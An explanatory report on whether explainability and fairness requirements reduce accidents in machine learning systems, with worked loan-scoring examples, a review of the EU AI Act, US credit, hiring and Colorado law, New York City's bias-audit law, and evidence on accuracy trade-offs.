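# Whether explainability and fairness requirements reduce accidents in machine learning systems

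## What counts as an accident, an explanation and a fairness requirement?

Machine learning systems are programs whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Banks use them to score loan applicants, hospitals to identify high-risk patients, and police forces to match faces. These programs can be hard to understand and can treat some groups worse than others, so lawmakers, standards bodies and companies increasingly impose two kinds of rule on them. An explainability requirement obliges someone to make a system's workings, or its individual outputs, understandable to a stated audience. A fairness requirement limits how much a system's decisions or errors may differ between groups, or obliges someone to measure and report the differences.

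People defend explainability and fairness requirements partly on principle. Someone a bank turns down may deserve a reason even if the reason changes nothing. People also defend these requirements as a way to prevent harm, which *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes as the underlying goal of most attempts to govern AI. The claim that they prevent harm is causal, and testing it requires careful definitions, beginning with "accident".

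### Accidents, misuse and attacks

Engineers define an accident as an undesired or unplanned event that causes harm. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned parts, gives this definition and counts stress and financial loss as harm, along with injury and property damage. For machine learning, the definition must also exclude harm caused by misuse or attacks. Misuse means using a working system for harmful ends, as users of the forum 4chan did when they had a voice generator imitate celebrities saying hateful things. An attack means interfering with the system or its inputs, for instance by putting stickers on a stop sign so that a car's vision software misreads it.

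The line between accidental and intentional harm is not sharp. Hoffmann, who sorted cases from a public database of AI incidents, treats intention as a spectrum, with a good deal of negligence and recklessness in the middle, and classes a case as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects to calling harm "unintended" when the malfunction behind it was foreseeable. This objection matters a great deal for blame but less for prevention, since a foreseeable accident is the kind that a rule might have stopped.

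*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from a Georgetown University research centre, divides AI failures into three classes and illustrates them with invented scenarios, most of which draw on real events.

- **Robustness:** abnormal or unexpected inputs make the system malfunction. A phone app for spotting skin cancer does well in field tests, but its developer trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe. It misses cancers on darker skin, and hundreds of Black patients die.
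- **Specification:** the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator wanted. During a wildfire, navigation apps direct drivers onto side roads with little traffic. The roads are empty because the residents have evacuated.
- **Assurance:** people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Software that assigns ambulances to hospitals starts sending calls from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens. Dispatchers notice and do nothing, because its odd decisions had always turned out well before.

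Arnold and Toner discuss explainability under assurance. They say that if people could determine why a system acts as it does, they could anticipate how it will act and fix problems early. Fairness has no class of its own, but fairness testing could find failures in the existing classes. For example, a developer who had compared the skin cancer app's accuracy across skin tones would have found a robustness failure. The classes describe how systems fail and do not by themselves separate accidents from attacks. In one robustness scenario, for instance, insurgents paint patterns on school buses to deceive a military targeting system.

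### Is a biased decision an accident?

Accidents can be defined narrowly, as errors and malfunctions only, or broadly enough to include biased decisions. Arnold and Toner use the broad definition, listing racial and gender discrimination by software among accidents that have already happened, and Hoffmann's category of "AI failure" includes biased output. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review backed by several governments, placed bias under "risks from malfunctions". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept only reliability and loss of control under that heading in the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They had narrowed the whole review to risks at the frontier of AI capability, so the change does not show whether they consider bias a malfunction.

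European law leans towards the broad reading. Under the European Union's AI Act, a "serious incident" can be a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 3*). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives two examples about credit. In one, a scoring system wrongly marks a person as unreliable and the lender refuses the loan. In the other, a system excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods or whose names come from a certain region. The wrong score is clearly an error, but the exclusion might involve no malfunction, since software can predict repayment quite accurately and still treat a neighbourhood unlawfully. Under the draft, a breach of rights is reportable only if it interferes with them significantly and on a large scale. The Future Society (2026), a policy organisation, listed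 inconsistent and unclear definitions of "AI incidents" among the problems raised at its 2025 Athens roundtable.

How broadly "accident" is defined can settle the question before anyone looks at evidence. Suppose a fairness rule works as intended and a bank stops excluding the neighbourhood. On the broad reading, every such exclusion was an accident, so accidents of that kind have fallen by definition. On the narrow reading, one would still have to find out whether the bank now makes fewer mistaken refusals. Even the broad reading guarantees a fall only in the biased decisions. If the change also made the scores less accurate for everyone, the total number of accidents could rise.

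Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make a serious case for the broad reading in *What Is AI Safety?*. They argue that the field should cover all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias, because arbitrary lines between kinds of harm lead to poor priorities. This is a good reason to count bias as harm, but it doesn't show that any particular fairness rule reduces bias. They also point out that transparency may have value in itself, in which case a transparency rule could be worth having even if it prevented no accidents.

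### Two ways to explain a loan refusal

A bank might use a model to estimate the risk that an applicant will default, and refuse anyone at or above a set level. The simplest such model is a scorecard. It might add 20 points for each missed payment in the past year and 10 points for a job held less than a year, with refusal at 50. An applicant with two missed payments and a new job scores 50 and is refused, and anyone can see that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment. A scorecard is an inherently interpretable model, meaning its form is simple enough for a person to read how each input affects the output.

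Many models are too large to read in this way, so developers use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. The method may change the inputs and record how the output changes, without examining the model's internals. Some methods fit a simple model that imitates the large one for cases similar to the applicant's. Others look for a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income.

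A feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation that assigns each input a share of the responsibility for an output. SHAP, a widely used method, defines an input's share as its average contribution when added to each possible combination of the other inputs. Suppose the bank's larger model estimates a 20% risk for the average applicant and 45% for this one, who differs from the average only in her missed payments and new job. With the missed payments alone, the estimate would be 35%, and with the new job alone, 25%. The missed payments therefore add 15 points on their own and 20 when added after the job, so their share is 17.5 points. The job adds 5 points on its own and 10 when added after the missed payments, so its share is 7.5 points. The two shares add up to the 25-point difference between this applicant and the average one.

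These figures divide up the model's estimate. They don't show whether 45% is the right estimate, or whether missed payments cause default or are only correlated with it. Explanations also vary in faithfulness, the degree to which they reflect what the model computed. The scorecard's explanation is the computation itself, but a post-hoc method can introduce its own errors, such as leaving out a postcode that the model relied on.

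### Three measures of fairness

Fairness measures start from counts of right and wrong decisions. A bank normally doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, so suppose it lends to everyone for a trial period and records what the model would have decided. The figures below are invented.

| Model's decision and what happened | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, and the person defaulted (right) | 15 | 30 |
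| Refuse, but the person repaid (wrong) | 8 | 6 |
| Approve, and the person repaid (right) | 72 | 54 |
| Approve, but the person defaulted (wrong) | 5 | 10 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions. The model approves 77% of group A and 64% of group B, so it fails.

The model satisfies equalised odds, which requires both groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. A false positive here is a good borrower whom the model would refuse, and a false negative is a defaulter whom it would approve. The false positive rate is 10% in both groups (8 of 80 good borrowers in group A and 6 of 60 in group B), and the false negative rate is 25% in both (5 of 20 defaulters in group A and 10 of 40 in group B).

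Predictive parity requires that the same share of flagged people turn out to be true cases in every group. In group A, 15 of the 23 people the model would refuse defaulted, or 65%. In group B, 30 of 36 did, or 83%, so the model fails this requirement too.

So the same decisions can be fair by one measure and unfair by two others, and when groups default at different rates, an imperfect model cannot in general satisfy all three. Each measure fits a different complaint: demographic parity applies when an applicant compares groups' approval rates, equalised odds when a reliable borrower wants to know her chance of being wrongly refused, and predictive parity when someone wants to know how far to believe a refusal. The best-known dispute in this area began with false positives. As Hoffmann recounts, the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that COMPAS, a program that American courts used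 to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones.

### How a requirement could prevent harm

For either kind of requirement to prevent harm, somebody or something has to behave differently because of it. There are five plausible routes. A developer, meaning whoever builds the system, finds a defect before release. An operator, the person who works with the outputs, catches a wrong one. A person on the receiving end contests a decision. Investigators learn from a failure. Or errors fall in a group that the system had served badly. (The AI Act uses "operator" more widely, for businesses from makers to importers, and calls the organisation that puts a system to use the "deployer".)

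Compliance shows only that someone met the rule. The *Safety* chapter separates evidence that a product behaves safely in the field from evidence that its makers followed a responsible process, and notes that safety cases usually combine them. For a new medical device that uses machine learning, the US Food and Drug Administration wants test results for the model, a clinical trial of the whole product and proof of sound engineering practice. A bank that gives reasons for every refusal has supplied something like proof of sound practice. A careful process may well catch hazards, but nobody has yet checked whether fewer people are harmed. Even a measurable improvement to one part of a system can leave the danger unchanged. In an example the chapter borrows from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher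 and the explosion worse.

The most direct way explanations could reduce accidents is by helping developers find defects before release. Suppose the bank's training data include a field that clerks filled in only after a customer had fallen behind on payments. The model will do very well in the developer's tests but badly with new applicants, for whom the field is blank. A pattern like this, which predicts the answer in the training data but fails in use, is called a shortcut. An attribution that gave most of the weight to that field could expose it. To test whether explanations help, researchers could give comparable teams models with known defects, provide explanations to only some of the teams, and count the defects and false alarms each team reports. They would also need to show that the repaired models go wrong less often in use.

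An operator's case is harder, because a loan officer who reads the model's reasons may spot a mistake or may be persuaded to accept a wrong output, which is called overreliance. A useful study therefore has to include cases in which the model errs, and compare the decisions of officers who see explanations with those of officers who see only the output. Asking officers what they think of the explanations can't replace this comparison, and neither can showing that a human checks the output. Hoffmann describes voice-recognition software that the testing company ETS used to catch people sitting English tests in place of UK immigrants. The software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two staff members had to agree to invalidate a result, and they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests.

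In at least one case, contesting decisions exposed a fault. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care for people with disabilities, and many recipients lost hours although their condition had not changed. Hoffmann reports that neither the state agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software, by which time people had already lost care. The software had mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of recipients. To show that an explainability requirement has the same effect as the lawsuit, we would need to know how many people contest decisions with and without an explanation, how many wrong decisions they overturn, and whether anyone then fixes the fault for those who never complained.

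Investigators need faithful explanations, because a misleading one will send them after the wrong cause. The European Commission's draft guidance describes developers' duty to investigate serious incidents, assess the risk, take corrective action, and tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could obscure what went wrong. Proof that explanations prevent harm in this way would be a larger fall in repeat failures where investigators had usable explanations than where they did not. Collections of press reports cannot easily provide this proof, because they over-represent incidents that attract attention.

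Fairness requirements most directly affect errors in a badly served group, where compliance can be especially misleading. Suppose an earlier version of the bank's model wrongly refused 8 of the 80 good borrowers in group A and 12 of the 60 in group B, rates of 10% and 20%. With better data on group B, the bank might cut its 12 wrongful refusals to 6, which would close the gap and reduce the total from 20 to 14. It could also close the gap by wrongly refusing 8 more good borrowers in group A, which would raise the total to 28. This is called levelling down, which means achieving equality by making results worse for the better-served group without helping the other. The bank could truthfully report a gap of zero in both cases, so only the number of errors in each group before and after the change would show which had happened.

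## How are these requirements imposed on systems in use?

A bank that uses a loan model faces very different rules in the European Union and the United States. In the EU, a single law, the AI Act, covers credit scoring, hiring software, face recognition and many medical devices. The United States has no equivalent, so a lender there must follow a credit law from the 1970s, civil rights law and any relevant state laws. Aviation, road vehicles and medicine had safety rules before machine learning existed, and regulators are now adapting them.

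### Five articles of the EU AI Act

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, recruitment or marking exams. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as software in robot-assisted surgery. The European Commission's *AI Act* page justifies the rules partly on the basis that people often can't find out why a system made a decision, which makes it hard to assess whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists more of the risks behind the duties: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, attacks, and lack of transparency. Lawmakers thus treated lack of transparency as a risk in itself, alongside the failures it can hide.

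Fairness requirements apply mainly to the data. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 10*, developers must train and test on data that are sufficiently representative of the people and places a system is meant for. They must also examine the data for biases likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take "appropriate measures" against any they find. The skin cancer app in Arnold and Toner's scenario, built mainly on northern European data, would have had trouble meeting these requirements. But the article doesn't specify a measure of fairness or a maximum gap between groups, so a loan model that satisfies equalised odds but not demographic parity could be acceptable or not, depending on which measure the developer or a later technical standard adopts.

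Developers need to know who belongs to which group to check for bias, but European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health and other sensitive traits. The Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and if they delete the sensitive data afterwards. In 2026 the European Union extended this exception to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, but the extension does not require bias checks.

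Article 13 is the main provision on explanations. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the instructions must cover the system's accuracy, circumstances that might make it dangerous, its performance on particular groups "when appropriate", and its capacity to explain its output "where applicable". Those two qualifications give developers wide discretion. A developer may choose an inherently interpretable model, a post-hoc explanation or just a well-written manual, and the article includes no test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

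Article 14, on human oversight, comes closest to stating that such requirements reduce accidents. In the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the aim of oversight is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the Act's term for a tendency towards overreliance. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that responsibility for countering this bias falls unevenly on developers and deployers. In practice, a loan officer can also know all about automation bias and still give in to it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible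 exemptions for police and border authorities. The English-test case that Hoffmann described gives some reason to doubt this safeguard, because two staff members had to agree in that case too.

Article 15's duties most resemble conventional safety engineering. Developers must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it while the system is in use. They must also declare the accuracy in the instructions, as Holistic AI's copy of the article sets out, and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine, whose images differ from those the model was trained on. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* also covers systems that keep learning after release, where biased outputs can become training data. A bank that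 wrongly refuses good borrowers from one neighbourhood never sees them repay, so it has no repayment data from them to correct the next version of its model.

Article 15 makes the other articles harder to evaluate, because developers will have to meet all of them at about the same time. If accidents then fall, better robustness testing could be the cause, and the explanations might have contributed nothing.

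The fifth provision, *Article 86* in the European Commission's text, gives anyone seriously affected by a high-risk system's output the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the listed uses, though not critical infrastructure, and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, presents it in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) as a way to challenge unfair or erroneous decisions. To challenge a bank's decision, an applicant would need to know which facts the bank relied on, because a general description of the scoring process would not help her spot a wrong one.

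### The delay to 2027 and 2028

For the listed uses, such as credit scoring, the Omnibus postponed the start of Articles 10, 13, 14 and 15 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For safety components of regulated products, it postponed the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A developer who follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. Without standards, a developer has to guess what counts as an "appropriate" measure against bias. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and complains that the EU merely gave itself more time.

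Lawmakers did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026 according to the dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so probably no one can use the right in practice yet.

The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied in the EU since 2018, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to a customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

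Many systems will be exempt from the new duties even after 2027. If a developer has already put a system on the market, the Act will not apply to it unless its design changes significantly, and the developer may keep selling copies. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption might lead a vendor to put off a major repair to an old credit model, because the repair would make the whole Act apply to it.

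As of December 2026, nobody has yet had to follow the main European rules, so there is no evidence of whether they reduce accidents. Europe may also lack a baseline for judging them later. The duty to report serious incidents covers high-risk systems, so systematic reports will probably begin only when the other duties do. A rise in reported accidents in 2028 might therefore reflect only better reporting.

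Because the compliance dates are staggered, researchers could compare the listed uses with regulated products during the eight months when only the listed uses have to comply. They could also compare new systems with older, exempt ones. Both comparisons would be confounded, because recruitment software and surgical robots fail in different ways, and older models may be worse than new ones for reasons unrelated to the law.

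### From the legal text to a loan officer's screen

If a software company sells the loan model to the bank, Article 14 obliges the company to supply it in a way that lets loan officers interpret the output correctly. The company has to turn that requirement into engineering work. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for developers, links explainability techniques to several clauses of Article 13, including the one on measures that help deployers interpret outputs. The example below shows one plausible version of the work, using the invented applicant whose estimated risk of default was 45%.

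The company first decides what an officer has to understand: that 45% is an estimate of risk and not a measure of character, which inputs raised the estimate, and when to distrust it. It then picks a feature attribution method and tests it, perhaps by changing one input at a time and checking that the estimate moves as the attribution suggests. The company records the method, its known weaknesses and the model's error rates for groups A and B in the instructions for use.

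The officer's screen shows the applicant's estimate next to the 20% average. The two contributions, 17.5 points for missed payments and 7.5 for the new job, appear below it. A warning appears if an applicant is unlike the people in the training data, and a button lets the officer set the estimate aside and record a reason.

Finally, before anyone can sell the product, the company must compile technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. For credit scoring, the company does this assessment itself. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor.

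Each step produces something an inspector can check: a test report, a manual, a screen, or a signed declaration. An inspector could find all of these in order at a bank where officers accept every output from the model. A more demanding company could run a trial with real officers before release, and hold back the product if the screen did not help them catch the model's errors. Articles 13 and 14 do not specifically require such a trial.

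Training requirements are also weak. Since February 2025 organisations have had a general duty concerning their staff's understanding of AI, but the Omnibus softened it. They must now take measures to support "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A separate duty, which does not yet apply, will still require deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people.

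### Lending and hiring in the United States

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since 1976, when Congress added the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires them to give the specific principal reasons. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. A bank that refused her because of missed payments and a short time in her job would have to name both, but it would not have to tell her how each counted against her or what would have changed the result. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, told lenders that they must still give specific reasons when they use a model too complex to explain.

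The Senate committee responsible for the duty to explain credit refusals expected stated reasons to discourage discrimination and to give applicants a chance to correct the mistake when a lender had acted on wrong information. Fifty years of explained refusals are not a good test of whether this works, because the duty covers lenders across the whole country and so leaves no comparable set of unexplained refusals.

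American fairness law relies less on measurement in advance and more on the threat of lawsuits. Under a disparate-impact rule, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms one protected group much more than others and lacks a good enough justification, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Congress wrote this rule into employment law in 1991, but federal agencies have since backed away from it. An executive order of April 2025 told them to give such cases low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from Regulation B. Job applicants can still sue, and in May 2025 a federal court in California let a case against Workday, a maker of hiring software, proceed as a collective action on behalf of applicants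 aged 40 and over.

Colorado tried something closer to the European approach. In 2024 it became the first state to pass comprehensive AI regulations, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Its act would have required developers and deployers to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in areas such as lending, hiring and housing. Deployers would also have had to assess their systems' impact and give reasons for adverse decisions. A federal executive order of December 2025 singled out the act for criticism, on the grounds that its fairness requirement "may even force AI models to produce false results".

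The act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, weeks before the original was due to start. The new law has no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It centres on notice, documentation and consumer rights where automated tools "materially influence" important decisions, and it is due to start on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Deployers will also owe people a plain-language explanation, a chance to correct their data and meaningful human review, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. Colorado therefore kept a form of explainability requirement but dropped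 its broadest fairness requirement before its effects could be observed.

### Aircraft, cars and medical devices

The AI Act's high-risk articles don't apply directly to aircraft or cars, and since the Omnibus they no longer apply directly to machinery. The EU is adding similar requirements to each sector's laws instead. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). EASA expects them to "maintain the current level of safety" while benefiting innovation and efficiency. That is a reasonable goal when accidents are already rare, but it means accident figures will not change if the rules succeed.

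EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning separates the explanations that pilots and air traffic controllers need during operations from those that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need before or afterwards. A pilot with seconds to act needs a short, timely explanation, while an investigator needs recorded data detailed enough to reconstruct what the system did.

Carmakers use voluntary standards from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working camera fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends safety engineering to AI components in vehicles. The main result of applying it is an argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Explainability can support this argument, mostly by helping engineers, rather than drivers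 or passengers, understand the component, but it is uncertain whether existing explanation methods are reliable enough for this purpose.

A 2016 US statute exempts some software that advises doctors from medical device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so does not have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the exemption. For AI that does count as a device, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that developers report performance for different groups of patients and tell users about the model's limits.

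The exemption makes sense only if doctors catch bad recommendations when they can see the basis for them. If they tend not to, an explanation will have helped exempt a product from testing that might have revealed its faults.

| Rule | Who should receive the explanation | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Deployers and operators | Appropriate use; preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and rights |
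| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | None in the article; consumer groups want it for contesting decisions |
| US credit law | The refused applicant | Discouraging discrimination and correcting mistakes |
| EASA's guidance and proposal | Engineers, certifiers, operators and investigators | Maintaining the current level of safety |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Mainly engineers and safety assessors | Avoiding unreasonable risk |
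| FDA exemption for advice to doctors | Doctors | Letting them judge a recommendation for themselves |

Only the aviation rules clearly provide for investigators. The vehicle standards are the most directly connected to accidents in the narrow sense, and under them explainability is one of many kinds of supporting evidence.

### What happened to New York City's bias audits

Unlike most of these rules, New York City's Local Law 144 has a compliance record that researchers have examined. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare groups' selection rates. The law sets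 no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents as a job seeker might. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, just under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. People outside a company can't tell whether it has posted no audit because it has no such tool, because it concluded that its tool falls outside the law, or because it is ignoring the law.

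Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may have shaped which audits were published. If employers with bad results tend to conclude that the law doesn't apply to them, the published ratios will look fine however biased the hiring tools are.

In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about the law and concluded that it had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Its definitions of a covered tool and an independent auditor were so unclear that auditors, vendors and employers had to work out what the law meant in practice.

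Enforcement did little to make up for this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department in charge. The department relied on complaints and had received two in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% were misdirected. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

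Job seekers could hardly have complained more often, because someone screened out by a tool usually doesn't know that it did so or how it treated other people. The weak record is therefore better evidence about this law's design than about bias audits in general. A law with a clear scope, a public register of tools and an inspector who didn't wait for complaints might achieve much better compliance. Even then, an employer could raise its impact ratio, which compares how often each group gets through, without rejecting fewer people who would have been good at the job.

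## Do the requirements make systems less accurate?

If an explainability or fairness requirement stops a developer from using the most accurate model available, it could cause accidents as well as prevent them. The argument for expecting a loss of accuracy starts with a short piece of mathematics.

### The restricted-set argument

Let F be the set of all the models a developer could build. Let L(f) be the expected loss of a model f, which is its average error, with each kind of error weighted by how much it matters. A requirement rules out some models and leaves a smaller set, R. The best model in R also belongs to F, so it cannot have a lower loss than the best model in F:

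min L(f) over R ≥ min L(f) over F

This holds whether R contains only models that a person can read or only models that approve both groups at the same rate.

The two sides are equal, and the requirement doesn't reduce accuracy, if the best model in F already complies or ties with one that does. They are also equal if the requirement doesn't restrict the choice of model. Adding a post-hoc explanation, for example, doesn't change the model, so a European developer could probably meet Article 13 of the AI Act without losing any accuracy.

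The argument also assumes that the developer can find the best model in each set, that the labels (the recorded outcomes from which the model learns) are correct, and that L measures what people care about. If any of these assumptions is false, a restriction can improve the results. For example, finding the best model would take unlimited data. With a limited sample, a very flexible model can learn quirks of the sample, and a simpler one may do better on new applicants.

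### Readable models on tables of data

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, is the best-known critic of using black-box models, which are too complex for people to follow, in high-stakes decisions. She argues that many data sets allow many different models with almost the same accuracy, and that some of these are likely to be simple enough for people to follow. According to *Transparent AI* (2025), she and her colleagues hold that interpretable models can match or even outperform black boxes in many high-stakes applications.

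Ties in accuracy between models are plausible wherever luck plays a large part in the outcome. Whether a borrower repays, for example, depends on job losses and illnesses that no application form records. This limits how accurate any model can be, and quite different models may reach that limit. But having many models with nearly equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that one of them is readable, so researchers have to test this on real data.

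In an early comparison cited in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand found that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining gap can still matter. Suppose predictive power means the reduction in errors compared with guessing, and a complex model cuts errors from 20% to 10%. A simple model with 90% of that power would cut them to 11%, a tenth more errors than the complex model makes. Johansson and colleagues found a similar pattern in 16 classification tasks from drug research. According to *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), the complex models were more accurate, but the loss of accuracy from using a readable model was limited.

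Readable models have improved since Hand's comparison. A generalised additive model works like the bank's scorecard, but with a curve for each input instead of a fixed number of points. It might add a lot of risk for the first missed payment and very little for the sixth. The total is still a sum, so a person can inspect each curve. The explainable boosting machine is a popular model of this type. The usual alternative is boosted trees, which combine hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones.

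*XNNTab* (2025) compares three black boxes with three readable models on seven data sets, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Boosted trees, one of the black boxes, scored highest on six data sets. The best readable model was at most 0.02 behind on five of those and 0.064 behind on the other. On the seventh data set, a readable model came first by 0.001. However, the best readable model on nearly every data set was the paper's own, a neural network designed to have readable internal features. Without it, only two older readable models remain, logistic regression and decision trees, and the largest gap grows to 0.19.

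*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison of 16 models on 51 data sets, picked by hand from 1,053. It ranks the models by Elo rating, the system used for chess players, in which a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss. In one table, the explainable boosting machine is rated 1292 and LightGBM, a version of boosted trees, is rated 1532. The 240-point gap implies that LightGBM would do better on about four data sets in five. Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, not by how much, so this result is compatible with the small differences in *XNNTab*.

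The ratings also provide little evidence of how models perform when conditions change. Erickson and colleagues included only data sets suited to a random split into training and test data, and left problems with changing conditions for later work. In a random split, a shortcut that works in the training data also works in the test data. Some of a complex model's lead could therefore come from patterns that will fail in use, though the benchmark doesn't show how much.

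A developer who wants a readable model may also have to try several. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, usually performed best at predicting quantities, such as prices. For sorting cases into two classes, such as repay or default, the best method varied between data sets, and the researchers could not reliably predict it from a data set's characteristics. Methods designed to produce very compact models also took much longer to train. The study did not include black boxes, so it doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, developers lose by choosing a readable model. On that question, the researchers cite a comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues, which they call strong evidence against a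 trade-off.

For tables of data, the loss of accuracy seems to be small in most cases and large in a few. Even a small loss can affect many people. If a lender handles a million applications, a drop of half a percentage point in accuracy means 5,000 more wrong decisions. A bank could find out how much accuracy it would lose with a readable model by training both kinds of model on its own records and testing them on later applicants.

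The gap is much harder to close for images and language. *Transparent AI* predicts a larger gap where the data have very many dimensions or the patterns are subtle. In an X-ray, each input is the brightness of one pixel, and a curve showing how a single pixel affects the diagnosis would mean nothing to a doctor. A scorecard cannot summarise a contract or hold a conversation. If a law required inherently interpretable models for these tasks, developers would have to accept much worse performance or not offer the product.

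Giving up accuracy for a simple model might not make the system easier to understand. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* describes a study of real policy settings that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which supports Rudin. The study's other finding, that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain, does not support Rudin.

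### Fairness in bail, schools and housing

A fairness requirement limits R to decision rules that satisfy a chosen measure. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) worked out the consequences for courts that decide whether to detain people before trial. They score a rule by the number of violent crimes it prevents, minus c for each person it detains, where c is the harm of detaining one person as a fraction of the harm of one violent crime. The best unrestricted rule is then to detain everyone whose probability of committing a violent crime is at least c, regardless of race.

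Demographic parity usually requires a separate threshold for each group. Suppose a court detains white defendants with a risk of 10% or more and black defendants with a risk of 20% or more. It will then release a black defendant with a risk of 19% and detain a white defendant with a risk of 11%. Each time the court detains the lower-risk defendant instead of the higher-risk one, the expected number of crimes rises without changing the number of people in jail.

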